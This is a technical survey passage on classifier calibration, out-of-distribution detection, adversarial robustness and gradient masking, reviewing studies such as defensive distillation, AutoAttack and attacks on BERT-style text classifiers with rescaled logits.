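Krumpl and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers were better at detecting unfamiliar inputs only up to the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50, which classifies 76.2% of ImageNet images correctly. Detection improved with accuracy among networks below that level (a rank correlation of 0.38) but declined slightly among those above it (−0.08). Over all 56 networks the correlation was 0.04, although researchers have often assumed that detection improves with accuracy.

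Adversarially trained networks make up most of the rising part. The study included a series that differed in the perturbation budget used in training, measured here by Euclidean length. The AUROC is an average over all detectors and collections:

| Training budget | Accuracy | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.9% | 88.9% |
| 0.5 | 73.2% | 87.5% |
| 1 | 70.5% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 62.9% | 79.9% |
| 5 | 56.2% | 74.5% |

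Adversarial training made networks worse at detecting unfamiliar images, slightly with small perturbation budgets and much more with large ones. Networks trained with a limit on each pixel followed the same pattern, down to an AUROC of 70.6% at 8/255. These results don't show that the loss of accuracy caused the loss of detection. Adversarial training also compresses the gaps between logits, which could directly harm confidence-based scores, and those scores showed the steepest relationship between accuracy and detection. Part of the decline may also come from the detectors, since several of them worked best, or nearly so, on the standard network that their inventors had probably used to develop them.

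The most accurate network reached 80.9% accuracy but had a mean AUROC of only 74.3%, about the same as the adversarially trained network with a budget of 5. Its training recipe combined several modern techniques, including MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. Krumpl and colleagues found that these techniques squeeze the features into a smaller range. When they used the largest logit as the score and set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, the standard network also accepted 31% of photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals. The share rose to 58% with MixUp, 71% with CutMix, and 78% with the full recipe. Detectors based on distances or correlations between features were less affected. The few Vision Transformers in the study showed the same difference between detectors.

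The kind of unfamiliar image accounted for the largest share of the variation in AUROC, at 34%. The combination of network and detector accounted for 21%, more than the network alone (10%) or the detector alone (7%). A ranking of detectors on one standard network is therefore a poor guide to which will work best on another.

Good calibration on familiar images was also weak evidence that a network would be good at detecting unfamiliar ones. Networks with a lower ECE on familiar images were slightly better at detection overall, with a correlation of −0.17. Nearly all of that relationship came from the adversarially trained group, where the correlation was −0.33. In the other groups there was little or no relationship.

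### Faults in the test sets

A poor detection score can also come from a mistake in the benchmark. While testing a detector on scanned documents, Balachandran got an AUROC of 0.326, well below the 0.5 of random guessing. The test treated memos as the unfamiliar class, but memos were in both the network's training data and the detector's sample of familiar data. The detector correctly rated memos as familiar, and the benchmark counted this as an error.

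After Balachandran deleted memos from the training data and retrained the network, the same detector scored 0.911. The Mahalanobis score rose from 0.555 to 0.937 and the nearest-neighbour score from 0.634 to 0.924. Replacing memos with advertisements, a class the original network had never seen, gave 0.936 without retraining. Further experiments on newsgroup posts confirmed the problem and the correction.

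When a network has already learned the supposedly new class, a classifier trained with labels for both the familiar data and that class separates them almost perfectly, while detectors fitted only to familiar data do badly. Balachandran tested whether this pattern reveals the mistake by deliberately introducing it in tests of image networks. Checking for the pattern flagged 18 of 20 contaminated tests and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean ones.

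Test sets meant to be unfamiliar can also contain familiar objects. According to Balachandran, Bitterwolf and colleagues showed in 2023 that more than half the images in some collections widely used with ImageNet contained objects from ImageNet's classes. A detector that accepts such an image as familiar is arguably right. Bitterwolf and colleagues released a hand-cleaned replacement, which Krumpl and colleagues included among their eight collections.

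The error with the memos seems uncommon in established benchmarks. Balachandran applied the test to 24 standard pairings of familiar and unfamiliar image collections, and it flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. Balachandran attributes that result to the similarity of the two collections, not to contamination.

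## Do robust classifiers have better-calibrated confidence?

A trustworthy classifier would be both calibrated and robust, but the definitions don't require the two properties to occur together. Calibration compares confidence with accuracy, averaged over the inputs that the data source produces. Robustness depends on the worst input within the perturbation budget of each of those inputs. The data source may almost never produce these worst inputs, in which case changing the classifier's output on all of them would not change its ECE on ordinary data.

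All four combinations occur in a toy problem. Each input has a large feature, equal to +1 or −1, and a small feature, equal to +0.1 or −0.1. The label is plus or minus, and each feature's sign matches it 90% of the time. An attacker may change each feature by up to 0.2. Each classifier in the table predicts the sign of one feature and assigns the same confidence to all its predictions.

| Feature used | Confidence | ECE | Robust accuracy |
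|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.90 | 0 | 90% |
| Large | 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |
| Small | 0.90 | 0 | 0% |
| Small | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0% |

All four classifiers are 90% accurate on unaltered inputs. The attacker can always reverse the sign of the small feature but never that of the large one, regardless of the classifier's confidence. Temperature scaling never changes a predicted label, so it could turn either overconfident classifier into the calibrated one above it without changing its true robust accuracy.

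Any link between calibration and robustness must therefore come from the data or the training method, and finding one requires experiments.

### Easily attacked inputs

Even within one ordinary network, some inputs are much easier to attack than others. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) asked whether the network is worse calibrated on the easily attacked inputs. They used Carlini and Wagner's attack to search for the smallest change to each test image, in Euclidean length, that alters the predicted label. They ranked the images by the size of this change, split them into ten equal groups, and compared confidence with accuracy in each group. They tested a ResNet on CIFAR-10 (91.4% accurate), a wider ResNet on CIFAR-100 (79.2%) and a 101-layer ResNet on ImageNet (77.7%).

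On all three datasets, average confidence was higher than accuracy in every group. Overconfidence was generally worst among the images easiest to attack, and ECE was close to zero among the hardest. On ImageNet, however, the network was relatively well calibrated on the very easiest images to attack. Qin and colleagues suggested that a larger training set and less overfitting might explain this.

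Ordinary overconfidence could produce both the pattern and the exception. In a two-class linear model, the smallest successful change is the margin divided by the length of the weight vector, so ranking inputs by how easy they are to attack is the same as ranking them by confidence. Suppose all the margins are twice as large as they should be, as in the earlier example of temperature scaling:

| Margin | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
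|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.562 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.150 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.953 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

The calibration gap is small right next to the decision boundary, largest a little further out, and negligible far away. Whether the most easily attacked tenth of the inputs looks worst calibrated depends on how many of them lie very close to the boundary. Deep networks are not linear, so how easily an input is attacked may carry information that its confidence doesn't, but the grouping experiment can't separate this from an effect of confidence alone.

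Qin and colleagues also trained each network five times and found that the predicted probabilities for easily attacked images varied most between runs. This also fits the explanation that these images lie near the decision boundary, since a slight shift in the boundary affects nearby images most.

They then used the ranking to improve calibration. Ordinary label smoothing lowers the training target for every example by the same amount. Their version, adaptive label smoothing, lowers it more for groups of examples on which the network is overconfident. Confidence itself can't define the groups, because a network is close to 100% confident on nearly all its training examples, but the distance to the boundary still varies. The method works as follows:

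1. Attack the training and validation images, rank each set by the smallest successful change, and split each into ten groups.
2. Start with a target $t_r = 1$ for the recorded class in every group $r$.
3. After each pass through the training data, measure confidence and accuracy on validation group $r$ and update the target for the matching training group:

$$t_r \leftarrow t_r - \alpha\,(\mathrm{conf}_r - \mathrm{acc}_r)$$

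Here $\alpha$ is a step size, and the target must be greater than $1/K$ and at most 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and a group has a confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.70, its target falls from 1 to 0.925. A group whose confidence equals its accuracy keeps its target.

These are the resulting ECE figures. The columns for corrupted images are averages over many kinds of corruption, and they come from different networks than the columns for clean images.

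| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.025 | 0.061 | 0.167 | 0.107 |
| Label smoothing | 0.011 | 0.028 | 0.101 | 0.081 |
| Adaptive smoothing, one group | 0.012 | 0.027 | 0.096 | 0.080 |
| Adaptive smoothing, ten groups | 0.006 | 0.023 | 0.064 | 0.069 |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 0.009 | 0.022 | 0.065 | 0.042 |

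Comparing one group with ten shows how much the ranking helps, because the rest of the method is the same. The ranking halved the error on CIFAR-10 and cut it by a third on the corrupted version, with smaller gains elsewhere. It also helped with unfamiliar images. The AUROC for telling CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images was 88.5%, compared with 83.2% for ordinary label smoothing.

The adaptive method's advantage over temperature scaling was less consistent. On clean CIFAR-100, the adaptive method had an ECE of 0.023, compared with 0.043 for temperature scaling. On corrupted CIFAR-100, temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.140. The adaptive method had an ECE of 0.142 when the researchers ran the attacks once in advance and 0.132 when they repeated them throughout training.

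The networks in these experiments were trained only on unaltered images, and the method isn't meant to make them robust. The results are evidence that an attack can help find the examples on which a network will be overconfident. They don't show whether robust networks are better calibrated, because that would require comparing different networks rather than different inputs to the same one.

### Robust networks and their ordinary counterparts

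In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) paired each of 71 robust networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for adversarial robustness, with an ordinary network of the same architecture. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they trained the ordinary networks themselves, without adversarial training or extra data. They then measured average confidence separately on right and wrong predictions.

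The ordinary networks were highly confident in both cases. The robust ones were less confident in general and consistently less overconfident, even on unaltered images. But "overconfidence" here means the average confidence on wrong predictions, not miscalibration. The calibrated classifiers in the toy problem assign 0.9 confidence to every prediction, so their overconfidence is 0.9. Lowering their confidence to 0.6 would reduce their overconfidence to 0.6 but raise their ECE from zero to 0.3.

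Grabinski and colleagues recognise the difference and write that robust networks are "not always better calibrated" on clean data. They also report a mean calibration error on clean CIFAR-10 of 0.67 for ordinary networks and 0.19 for robust ones, but 0.67 can't be the usual ECE. Most of the ordinary networks were about 95% accurate and highly confident, and a network that is 95% accurate and always 0.99 confident has an ECE of only 0.04. Their general definition includes an exponent that can turn the average gap between confidence and accuracy into the largest gap at any confidence level, which might explain the number. In any case, the 0.67 isn't comparable with ECE figures from other studies.

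Confidence was also no better at finding mistakes on clean images. On average, the two groups performed about equally. In one example with a wide ResNet, the AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions was 93.3% for the ordinary network and 88.5% and 89.7% for two robust ones. (Under a PGD attack, confidence stopped being useful for this purpose in the ordinary networks but remained useful in the robust ones.)

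Adversarial training may not explain the whole difference in confidence, because many of the robust networks had also trained on extra data, while their ordinary counterparts had not. Architecture also affected confidence. Four networks had unusually low confidence on everything. They were the robust and ordinary versions of two designs, one that normalises its features and final weights and another that averages three networks.

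Two robust networks with unusual components were better at assigning high confidence to correct predictions and low confidence to wrong ones. One used a different downsampling method, and the other used adjustable activation functions instead of ReLU. These are single examples with different training recipes, so they are only weak evidence of what the components do.

### Why adversarial training might lower confidence

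Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, offer a theoretical reason for the lower confidence. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and the true probability of A at some input is $z$. With unlimited data, ordinary training makes the network output $z$. Now suppose an attacker can always lower the probability of the correct class by a fixed amount $\beta$. If the network outputs $\alpha$ for class A on the unaltered input, the expected loss under attack is

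$$-z\log(\alpha-\beta) - (1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1), \qquad\text{or}\qquad \alpha - \tfrac12 = (1-2\beta)\left(z-\tfrac12\right).$$

For $\beta$ below one half, adversarial training therefore shrinks every probability towards 0.5. With $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the best output is 0.82, so the network is underconfident by 0.08. An output of 0.9 would make the loss infinite, because an attacker could push the probability of B to zero on the 10% of inputs whose label is B. The shrinkage is larger for clearer inputs, rising from zero at $z = 0.5$ to 0.1 at $z = 1$, where the output is 0.9.

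Ledda and colleagues acknowledge that the result covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an equilibrium. The fixed $\beta$ is also a strong assumption. Suppose the attacker instead shifts the margin between the two logits by a fixed amount, here 1. With $z = 0.9$, minimising the expected loss then gives a margin of about 3.1 and a confidence of 0.96, which is *over*confident. This happens because the attack makes the loss on A inputs fall more steeply as the margin grows, while the loss on B inputs was already rising almost as steeply as it can. Real attacks fit neither description exactly, so we can't tell from theory alone which way adversarial training will push a network's confidence.

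Ledda and colleagues tested 23 robust networks from RobustBench, 15 on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet, using a signed version of ECE that is positive for underconfidence and negative for overconfidence. On unaltered images, 21 of the 23 were underconfident. The researchers also ran two PGD attacks, one to raise confidence in the predicted label and one to make the probabilities as equal as possible, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

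| Network | Data | Robust accuracy | No attack | Attack to raise confidence | Attack to lower confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (2019) | CIFAR-10 | 49.3% | 0.09 | −0.06 | 0.22 |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2021) | CIFAR-10 | 66.1% | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| ResNet-18 (2022) | CIFAR-10 | 52.5% | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| WideResNet-28-10 (2023) | CIFAR-10 | 67.3% | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-50 (2020) | ImageNet | 26.2% | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.11 |
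| Swin-L (2023) | ImageNet | 59.6% | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Median of 15 | CIFAR-10 | – | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Median of 8 | ImageNet | – | 0.14 | −0.06 | 0.22 |

Signed gaps can cancel between bins, so for the same bins, the ordinary ECE is at least as large as the signed figure. A median of 0.19 on clean CIFAR-10 therefore indicates poor calibration. For comparison, the overconfident 110-layer ResNet that Guo and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 had an ECE of 0.046.

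The initial underconfidence offered some protection. After the attack that raised confidence, only nine of the 23 networks were overconfident. A network that starts out underconfident by 0.39 becomes overconfident only after a large increase in confidence, but until then its probabilities are inaccurate.

Robust accuracy predicted calibration poorly. The two WideResNets in the table have nearly the same robust accuracy, but one is three times as underconfident as the other. Across the 15 CIFAR-10 networks, the rank correlation between robust accuracy and underconfidence on clean images is about 0.3. With so few networks, this is only weak evidence that more robust networks tend to be more underconfident.

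Robust accuracy was also a poor predictor of how far an attacker could move a network's uncertainty. Ledda and colleagues measured the difference between the highest and lowest entropy their attacks could produce for each image. This difference averaged 0.47 nats for a CIFAR-10 network with 63.4% robust accuracy and 0.92 nats for another with 63.9%, so protecting the label evidently doesn't protect the confidence to the same degree.

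### Less overconfident but worse calibrated

Ledda and colleagues didn't run the same measurements on ordinary networks, so their results can't show whether adversarial training improved or worsened calibration. Emde and colleagues made that comparison for one pair of networks on each dataset. They used an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, and measured ECE on unaltered images with equal numbers of predictions in each bin:

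| Training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.06% | 3.70% |
| Adversarial | 20.69% | 9.03% |

Adversarial training multiplied the calibration error by almost seven on CIFAR-10 and by more than two on ImageNet. The robust CIFAR-10 network was trained from scratch with a perturbation budget that rose to only 3/255. The robust ImageNet network was fine-tuned from an existing network, which might be one reason for the smaller effect. Two pairs of networks are a small sample, but differences of 18 and 5 percentage points are too large to be an effect of binning.

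The robust networks in this comparison also seem to have been underconfident. When Emde and colleagues used an attack to raise the ImageNet network's confidence in its predictions, its calibration error fell from 9.03% to 0.91%, which would be very unlikely if the network had already been overconfident.

The studies can be reconciled because adversarial training tends to lower confidence, which helps calibration only until confidence matches accuracy. For example, if two networks are both 90% accurate, one with a confidence of 0.95 on every image and the other with 0.70, the second is less overconfident but has an ECE of 0.20 instead of 0.05. Emde and colleagues cite Grabinski and colleagues for the claim that robust networks are better calibrated, although their own results without attack suggest the opposite.

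Whether adversarial training helps calibration therefore depends partly on how well calibrated the network would be without it. It could improve a badly overconfident network, but some recent designs are already underconfident without it, such as an ordinary ConvNeXt for which Hekler and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.094 on ImageNet. The two adversarially trained ConvNeXts in Ledda and colleagues' study were underconfident by 0.16 and 0.17. The studies used different training recipes, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the results are consistent with adversarial training lowering confidence that was already too low. The leaderboard networks all date from 2023 or earlier, so they provide no direct evidence about newer robust designs.

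All these figures describe networks before any correction. Temperature scaling removed most of the ordinary ConvNeXt's error on clean data. It might do much the same for a robust network, though probably not perfectly, because the temperature needed varies with confidence. Under Ledda and colleagues' formula with $\beta = 0.1$, correcting a confidence of 0.82 to 0.90 takes a temperature of 0.69, while correcting 0.66 to 0.70 takes 0.78. A temperature below 1 would also tend to raise confidence on attacked inputs, which would remove some of the protection that underconfidence provided.

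### Calibrated surrogate losses

Some theoretical papers on robustness use "calibrated" in a different sense, to describe a training loss rather than a classifier's confidence. The number of mistakes is a poor training objective because a small change in the weights usually leaves it the same, so training minimises a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is calibrated for a target loss if, at every input, getting the expected surrogate loss close enough to its minimum guarantees that the expected target loss is also close to its minimum.

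This property doesn't require probabilities. The hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-s)$, where $s$ is the score in favour of the correct class, is calibrated for ordinary classification error, although a classifier trained with it outputs only a score.

Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Corrigendum to: Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, proved that no convex loss of this kind is calibrated for robust classification with linear models. A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The target is the robust error, which counts a prediction as wrong if any change within the attacker's budget can make it wrong. In a two-class linear model with a weight vector of length 1, an attacker with a Euclidean budget of $\gamma$ can lower the correct class's score by $\gamma$, so a correct prediction survives only if its score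 is greater than $\gamma$.

Now take an input for which both labels are equally likely. If the model gives it a score of $s$, the expected value of a convex loss $\phi$ satisfies

$$\tfrac12\bigl[\phi(s)+\phi(-s)\bigr] \ge \phi(0),$$

so a score of zero always minimises the loss. But zero is the worst possible score for robustness, because an attacker can defeat the prediction whichever label is correct. The expected robust error is 1, while any score further than $\gamma$ from zero would reduce it to one half.

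With the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-s})$, the expected loss is 0.693 at a score of 0 and 0.813 at a score of 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, the robust error is 1 at a score of 0 and 0.5 at a score of 1. Minimising the surrogate loss therefore leads to the score with the higher robust error.

Some losses that aren't convex avoid the problem. One is a shifted ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 and is flat on both sides:

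$$\phi(s) = \min\Bigl\{1, \max\Bigl\{0, \frac{1-s+b}{2}\Bigr\}\Bigr\}$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$ and a shift of $b = 0.6$, the expected loss for the ambiguous input is 0.80 at a score of 0 and 0.65 at a score of 1, so minimising it moves the score away from the boundary. In a two-dimensional illustration, Bao and colleagues found that a shifted ramp loss left 1.2% of examples close enough to the boundary to be vulnerable, compared with 10.4% for a shifted hinge loss.

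The negative result depends on ambiguous inputs. Convex losses can be calibrated for robust error if the true probabilities stay at least a fixed distance from one half.

In *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) extended the negative result to generalised linear models and to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They also extended it to the worst value of a convex loss within the budget, the kind of objective that adversarial training minimises. They found an error in the original paper by Bao and colleagues, who had claimed that a calibrated surrogate is always consistent, meaning that minimising it over the whole data distribution also minimises the target.

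Bao and colleagues withdrew that claim in the corrigendum. Awasthi and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about the data, no continuous surrogate loss is consistent for robust error. Some are consistent under extra conditions, such as when the chosen class of models can reach the surrogate's minimum. These theorems imply that a low training loss doesn't guarantee a low robust error, but they don't imply that adversarial training fails in practice.

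The theorems provide no evidence about whether a robust network's confidence matches its accuracy, but robustness and calibration conflict at the ambiguous input. The correct probability for that input is 0.5, which corresponds to a logistic score of zero. Robustness requires a score well away from zero, which the logistic formula would turn into unjustified confidence. An ambiguous input therefore can't have both a stable label and an accurate probability if one score determines both and can change only gradually from one input to the next.

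## Can extreme confidence make a weak classifier look robust?

Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by the same positive number doesn't change its true robust accuracy. But it can greatly change the *measured* robust accuracy, because standard attacks follow the gradient of cross-entropy, which depends on the scale of the logits.

### How large logits stop a gradient attack

The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the list of predicted probabilities minus the true label, with the label written as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With two classes and a margin $m$ in favour of the correct one, the entry for the correct class is

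$$\sigma(m) - 1 = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

At a margin of 5, the gradient has a size of about 0.007. Multiplying the logits by ten raises the margin to 50 and shrinks the gradient to about 2 × 10⁻²², without moving the decision boundary.

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so even a gradient of 10⁻²² would be enough if the computer preserved it. But most networks run in 32-bit arithmetic, where the numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. When the margin exceeds about 17, the probability rounds to exactly 1, and software that computes the gradient as one minus the probability gets exactly zero. The attack then has no direction to move in and leaves the image unchanged. Researchers call it gradient masking when adversarial examples exist but the gradient doesn't lead to them.

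In the earlier linear model with 3,072 pixel values, an attack lowered the margin from 3 to −1.8. If every weight were ten times larger, the same change to the pixels would lower it from 30 to −18. The image would be just as vulnerable, but PGD couldn't take its first step, so a tester would count the image as robust. Starting from a random point wouldn't help, because random noise within the budget typically moves the margin of 30 by only about 0.5.

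With more than two classes, the scale also affects the direction of the attack. The gradient with respect to the input is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y),$$

so each wrong class counts in proportion to its probability. Very small logits make all the probabilities nearly equal, and the attack spends its budget pushing towards every wrong class at once instead of the nearest one. Extreme underconfidence can therefore hinder an attack too.

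Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated the problem on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, which made PGD ineffective, but dividing the logits by a constant made the attack much stronger. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, found that the same defence had a robust accuracy of 79.1% under PGD with ordinary cross-entropy, but 40.1% when they rescaled the logits at each step. For the other 14 CIFAR-10 networks they tested with a budget of 8/255, rescaling lowered robust accuracy by only 0.6 to 3.2 points. Masking this severe is thus uncommon among well-known defences, but it can nearly double the reported robust accuracy.

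Extreme confidence can also make undefended networks look robust. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary networks to tell marked bubbles on ballot papers from blank ones. Standard attacks on three convolutional networks failed on some images even with no limit on the perturbation. An unlimited attacker could replace a blank bubble with a marked one, so the attacks had to be at fault. Mahmood and colleagues traced the failures to gradients that had rounded to zero.

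### Defensive distillation

The best-known case began as a serious proposal for a defence. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted distillation, a method for training a small network to imitate a large one. In their version both networks had the same design:

1. Train a first network with its logits divided by a high temperature $T$, such as 100.
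2. Record the probabilities it assigns to each training image at that temperature.
3. Train a second network on those probabilities instead of the original labels, again at temperature $T$.
4. Use the second network with the temperature set back to 1.

Papernot and colleagues tested the defense with an attack that changes up to 112 pixels to make the network predict a chosen wrong class. At a temperature of 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed. The gradients also shrank, with an average size below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with eight images for the undefended network. They took the smaller gradients as evidence that the network had become smoother and less sensitive to its input.

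Carlini and Wagner (2016) gave a simpler explanation in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. Training at a temperature of 100 divides the logits by 100, so a network must learn a margin of 500 to produce a margin of 5. When the temperature goes back to 1, the softmax receives the full 500. They trained their own distilled network on digits, and the absolute values of its logits summed to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network.

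They then divided the logits by $T$ before computing the gradient and made two smaller changes to the attack. The modified attack fooled the distilled network on 96.4% of images, changing 36 pixels on average. It fooled an ordinary network on 86%, so there was no sign that distillation had made the network harder to fool.

One version of the original attack computed gradients from the logits instead of the softmax output, but it also failed on distilled networks, for a different reason. It gave equal importance to changes in every logit, including those of classes with no realistic chance of becoming the prediction, and the larger logits made this flaw worse.

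Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced stronger attacks that succeeded on every image tried, with or without distillation. Distillation raised the average Euclidean length of the change needed on CIFAR-10 from 0.33 to 0.60, but 0.60 spread over a whole image is only about 3 steps out of 255 per colour value. On digits, the older attack had failed more often as the distillation temperature rose, but the size of the change needed with the new attacks was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05).

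They also attacked the distilled network without using its gradients. They built adversarial examples on an ordinary network, altering each input until that network was very confident in the wrong class. When it favored the wrong class by a wide enough margin, essentially all of the examples also fooled the distilled network.

Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also worked against FGSM, the one-step attack. Carlini and Wagner found that it still worked against FGSM after they divided the logits by $T$, and wrote that they couldn't explain why. The defence is still not secure, since an attacker can use one of the methods that work.

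### The illusion of robustness in text classifiers

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, found the same effect in language processing. They fine-tuned three pretrained text networks (BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa) to classify film reviews as positive or negative, tweets by emotion and news articles by topic. They then tested the networks with four standard attacks that replace or misspell words. Such attacks typically begin by ranking the words in a text by how much each affects the predicted probability.

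Raina and colleagues deliberately made some networks extremely overconfident or underconfident by changing only the temperature. Other networks became overconfident by accident when trained with DDi, a recent form of adversarial training that divides the gradient of each weight update by its length. This division caused extreme overconfidence even without adversarial training. A likely reason is that batches the network already classifies confidently then influence the weights as much as batches it gets wrong, so the logits keep growing.

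The table shows DeBERTa's accuracy on film reviews under each attack, first with adversarial examples found on the network as served and then with examples found on a rescaled copy. "PGD training" means adversarial training with PGD on the network's internal representation of the words, combined with the same normalisation step.

| Network | Average confidence | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
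|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.08% | 31% | 18% | 20% | 20% |
| Made overconfident | 99.98% | 38% → 31% | 54% → 18% | 59% → 20% | 66% → 22% |
| Made underconfident | 50.00007% | 31% → 31% | 21% → 18% | 25% → 21% | 32% → 22% |
| DDi training | 99.97% | 39% → 32% | 57% → 18% | 61% → 23% | 67% → 23% |
| PGD training, normalised | 99.96% | 40% → 34% | 58% → 18% | 64% → 25% | 67% → 26% |

Overconfidence appeared to triple the accuracy under three of the four attacks, and rescaling removed nearly all of the gain. The second row is the clearest evidence, because that network assigns exactly the same labels as the ordinary one. Underconfidence had a smaller effect on film reviews but a large one on news articles, where it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 32% to 59%. (Overconfidence raised it to 85%.)

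Extreme confidence seems to have disrupted the ranking of words by importance. For TextFooler, the rank correlation between the ordinary network and the overconfident copy averaged only 0.29. Rounding is probably the cause, because with two classes, rescaling can't change the order of exact probabilities. The underconfident network is an extreme example, since its average confidence of 50.00007% is only about a dozen 32-bit floating-point steps above an even split.

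Raina and colleagues used ordinary temperature scaling to rescale the logits of the overconfident networks in the table. This didn't work for the underconfident network, whose average confidence was still 50.00004% afterwards, so the fitting procedure had evidently got stuck. For that network, they instead searched directly for the temperature at which an attack did the most damage, which produced the figures in the third row.

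Transferring adversarial examples from another network had worked against distillation but was much less effective here. The DDi network's accuracy was 49 to 52% on examples built on the ordinary network, compared with 18 to 32% after rescaling. A tester who relied on transfer alone would have concluded that DDi training helped.

Some gains were real. When Raina and colleagues left out the normalisation step, PGD training raised accuracy under PWWS from 20% to 27%, and rescaling didn't reduce it.

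### Does training at a high temperature help?

Raina and colleagues also tested whether training at a high temperature, without distillation, could produce a gain that rescaling would not remove. They trained DeBERTa on film reviews with the logits divided by 200, then fitted a new temperature before attacking the model.

| Training temperature | Unaltered reviews | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
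|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.6% | 32.4% | 18.8% | 21.4% | 21.1% |
| 200 | 87.6% | 35.8% | 26.8% | 31.5% | 35.2% |

The gain of 3 to 14 points came with a one-point drop in ordinary accuracy. Combining the high temperature with adversarial training also helped against every attack that the training hadn't used. Temperature during training affects which weights the network learns, so it can move the decision boundary, which temperature at test time can't do. But the network still misclassified at least about two-thirds of the attacked reviews. The test also used the fitted temperature instead of searching for the most damaging one, so some masking may remain.

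The reason for the gain is unclear. Raina and colleagues suggest that high-temperature training pushes the logits further apart, so an attack has to change them more. That can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying the logits by a constant also pushes them apart but increases the attack's effect on them by the same factor.

For images, the evidence of a real gain is weaker. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 at various temperatures and attacked it at a temperature of 1, as in the original tests of distillation. Raising the training temperature from 1 to 100 increased accuracy under PGD from 0% to 94%, almost the same as on unaltered images. An attack using Carlini and Wagner's loss, which compares logits directly, reduced the 94% to 37%, and Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the network isn't robust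 to attacks aimed at a chosen class. Even 37% probably overstates the network's robustness, because the same attack missed adversarial examples for the network trained at temperature 1. It left that network with 19% accuracy, although PGD had fooled it on every image.

### Rescaling as a test, and where it falls short

Anyone who reports robust accuracy should therefore also attack copies of the network whose logits have been rescaled, find the scale that gives the lowest accuracy, and check the resulting examples on the original network. Every example that a rescaled copy misclassifies is also misclassified by the original. The test takes little compute, and Raina and colleagues recommend it for all robustness evaluations.

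Another option is a loss that doesn't depend on the scale. Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio,

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For a correct prediction with logits 10, 7 and 2, it equals −3/8, and it still does if all three are ten times larger. The formula needs at least three classes, so Mahmood and colleagues had to modify it for their ballots.

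A single scale for the whole test set may not suit every image. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) describes an adversarially trained network whose masking showed only when the attack scaled the logits, and notes that searching for a single scale is not an optimal attack. Yu and colleagues' method adjusts the scale for each image at every step, but it doesn't always find the worst case either. It reduced one CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy to 47.1%, while AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, reduced it to 39.8%.

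Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. It combines two improved versions of PGD with an attack that uses no gradients and another called FAB. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) proves that the scale of the logits does not affect FAB. When Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to over 50 published networks, robust accuracy was more than 10 points below the reported figure for 13 of them.

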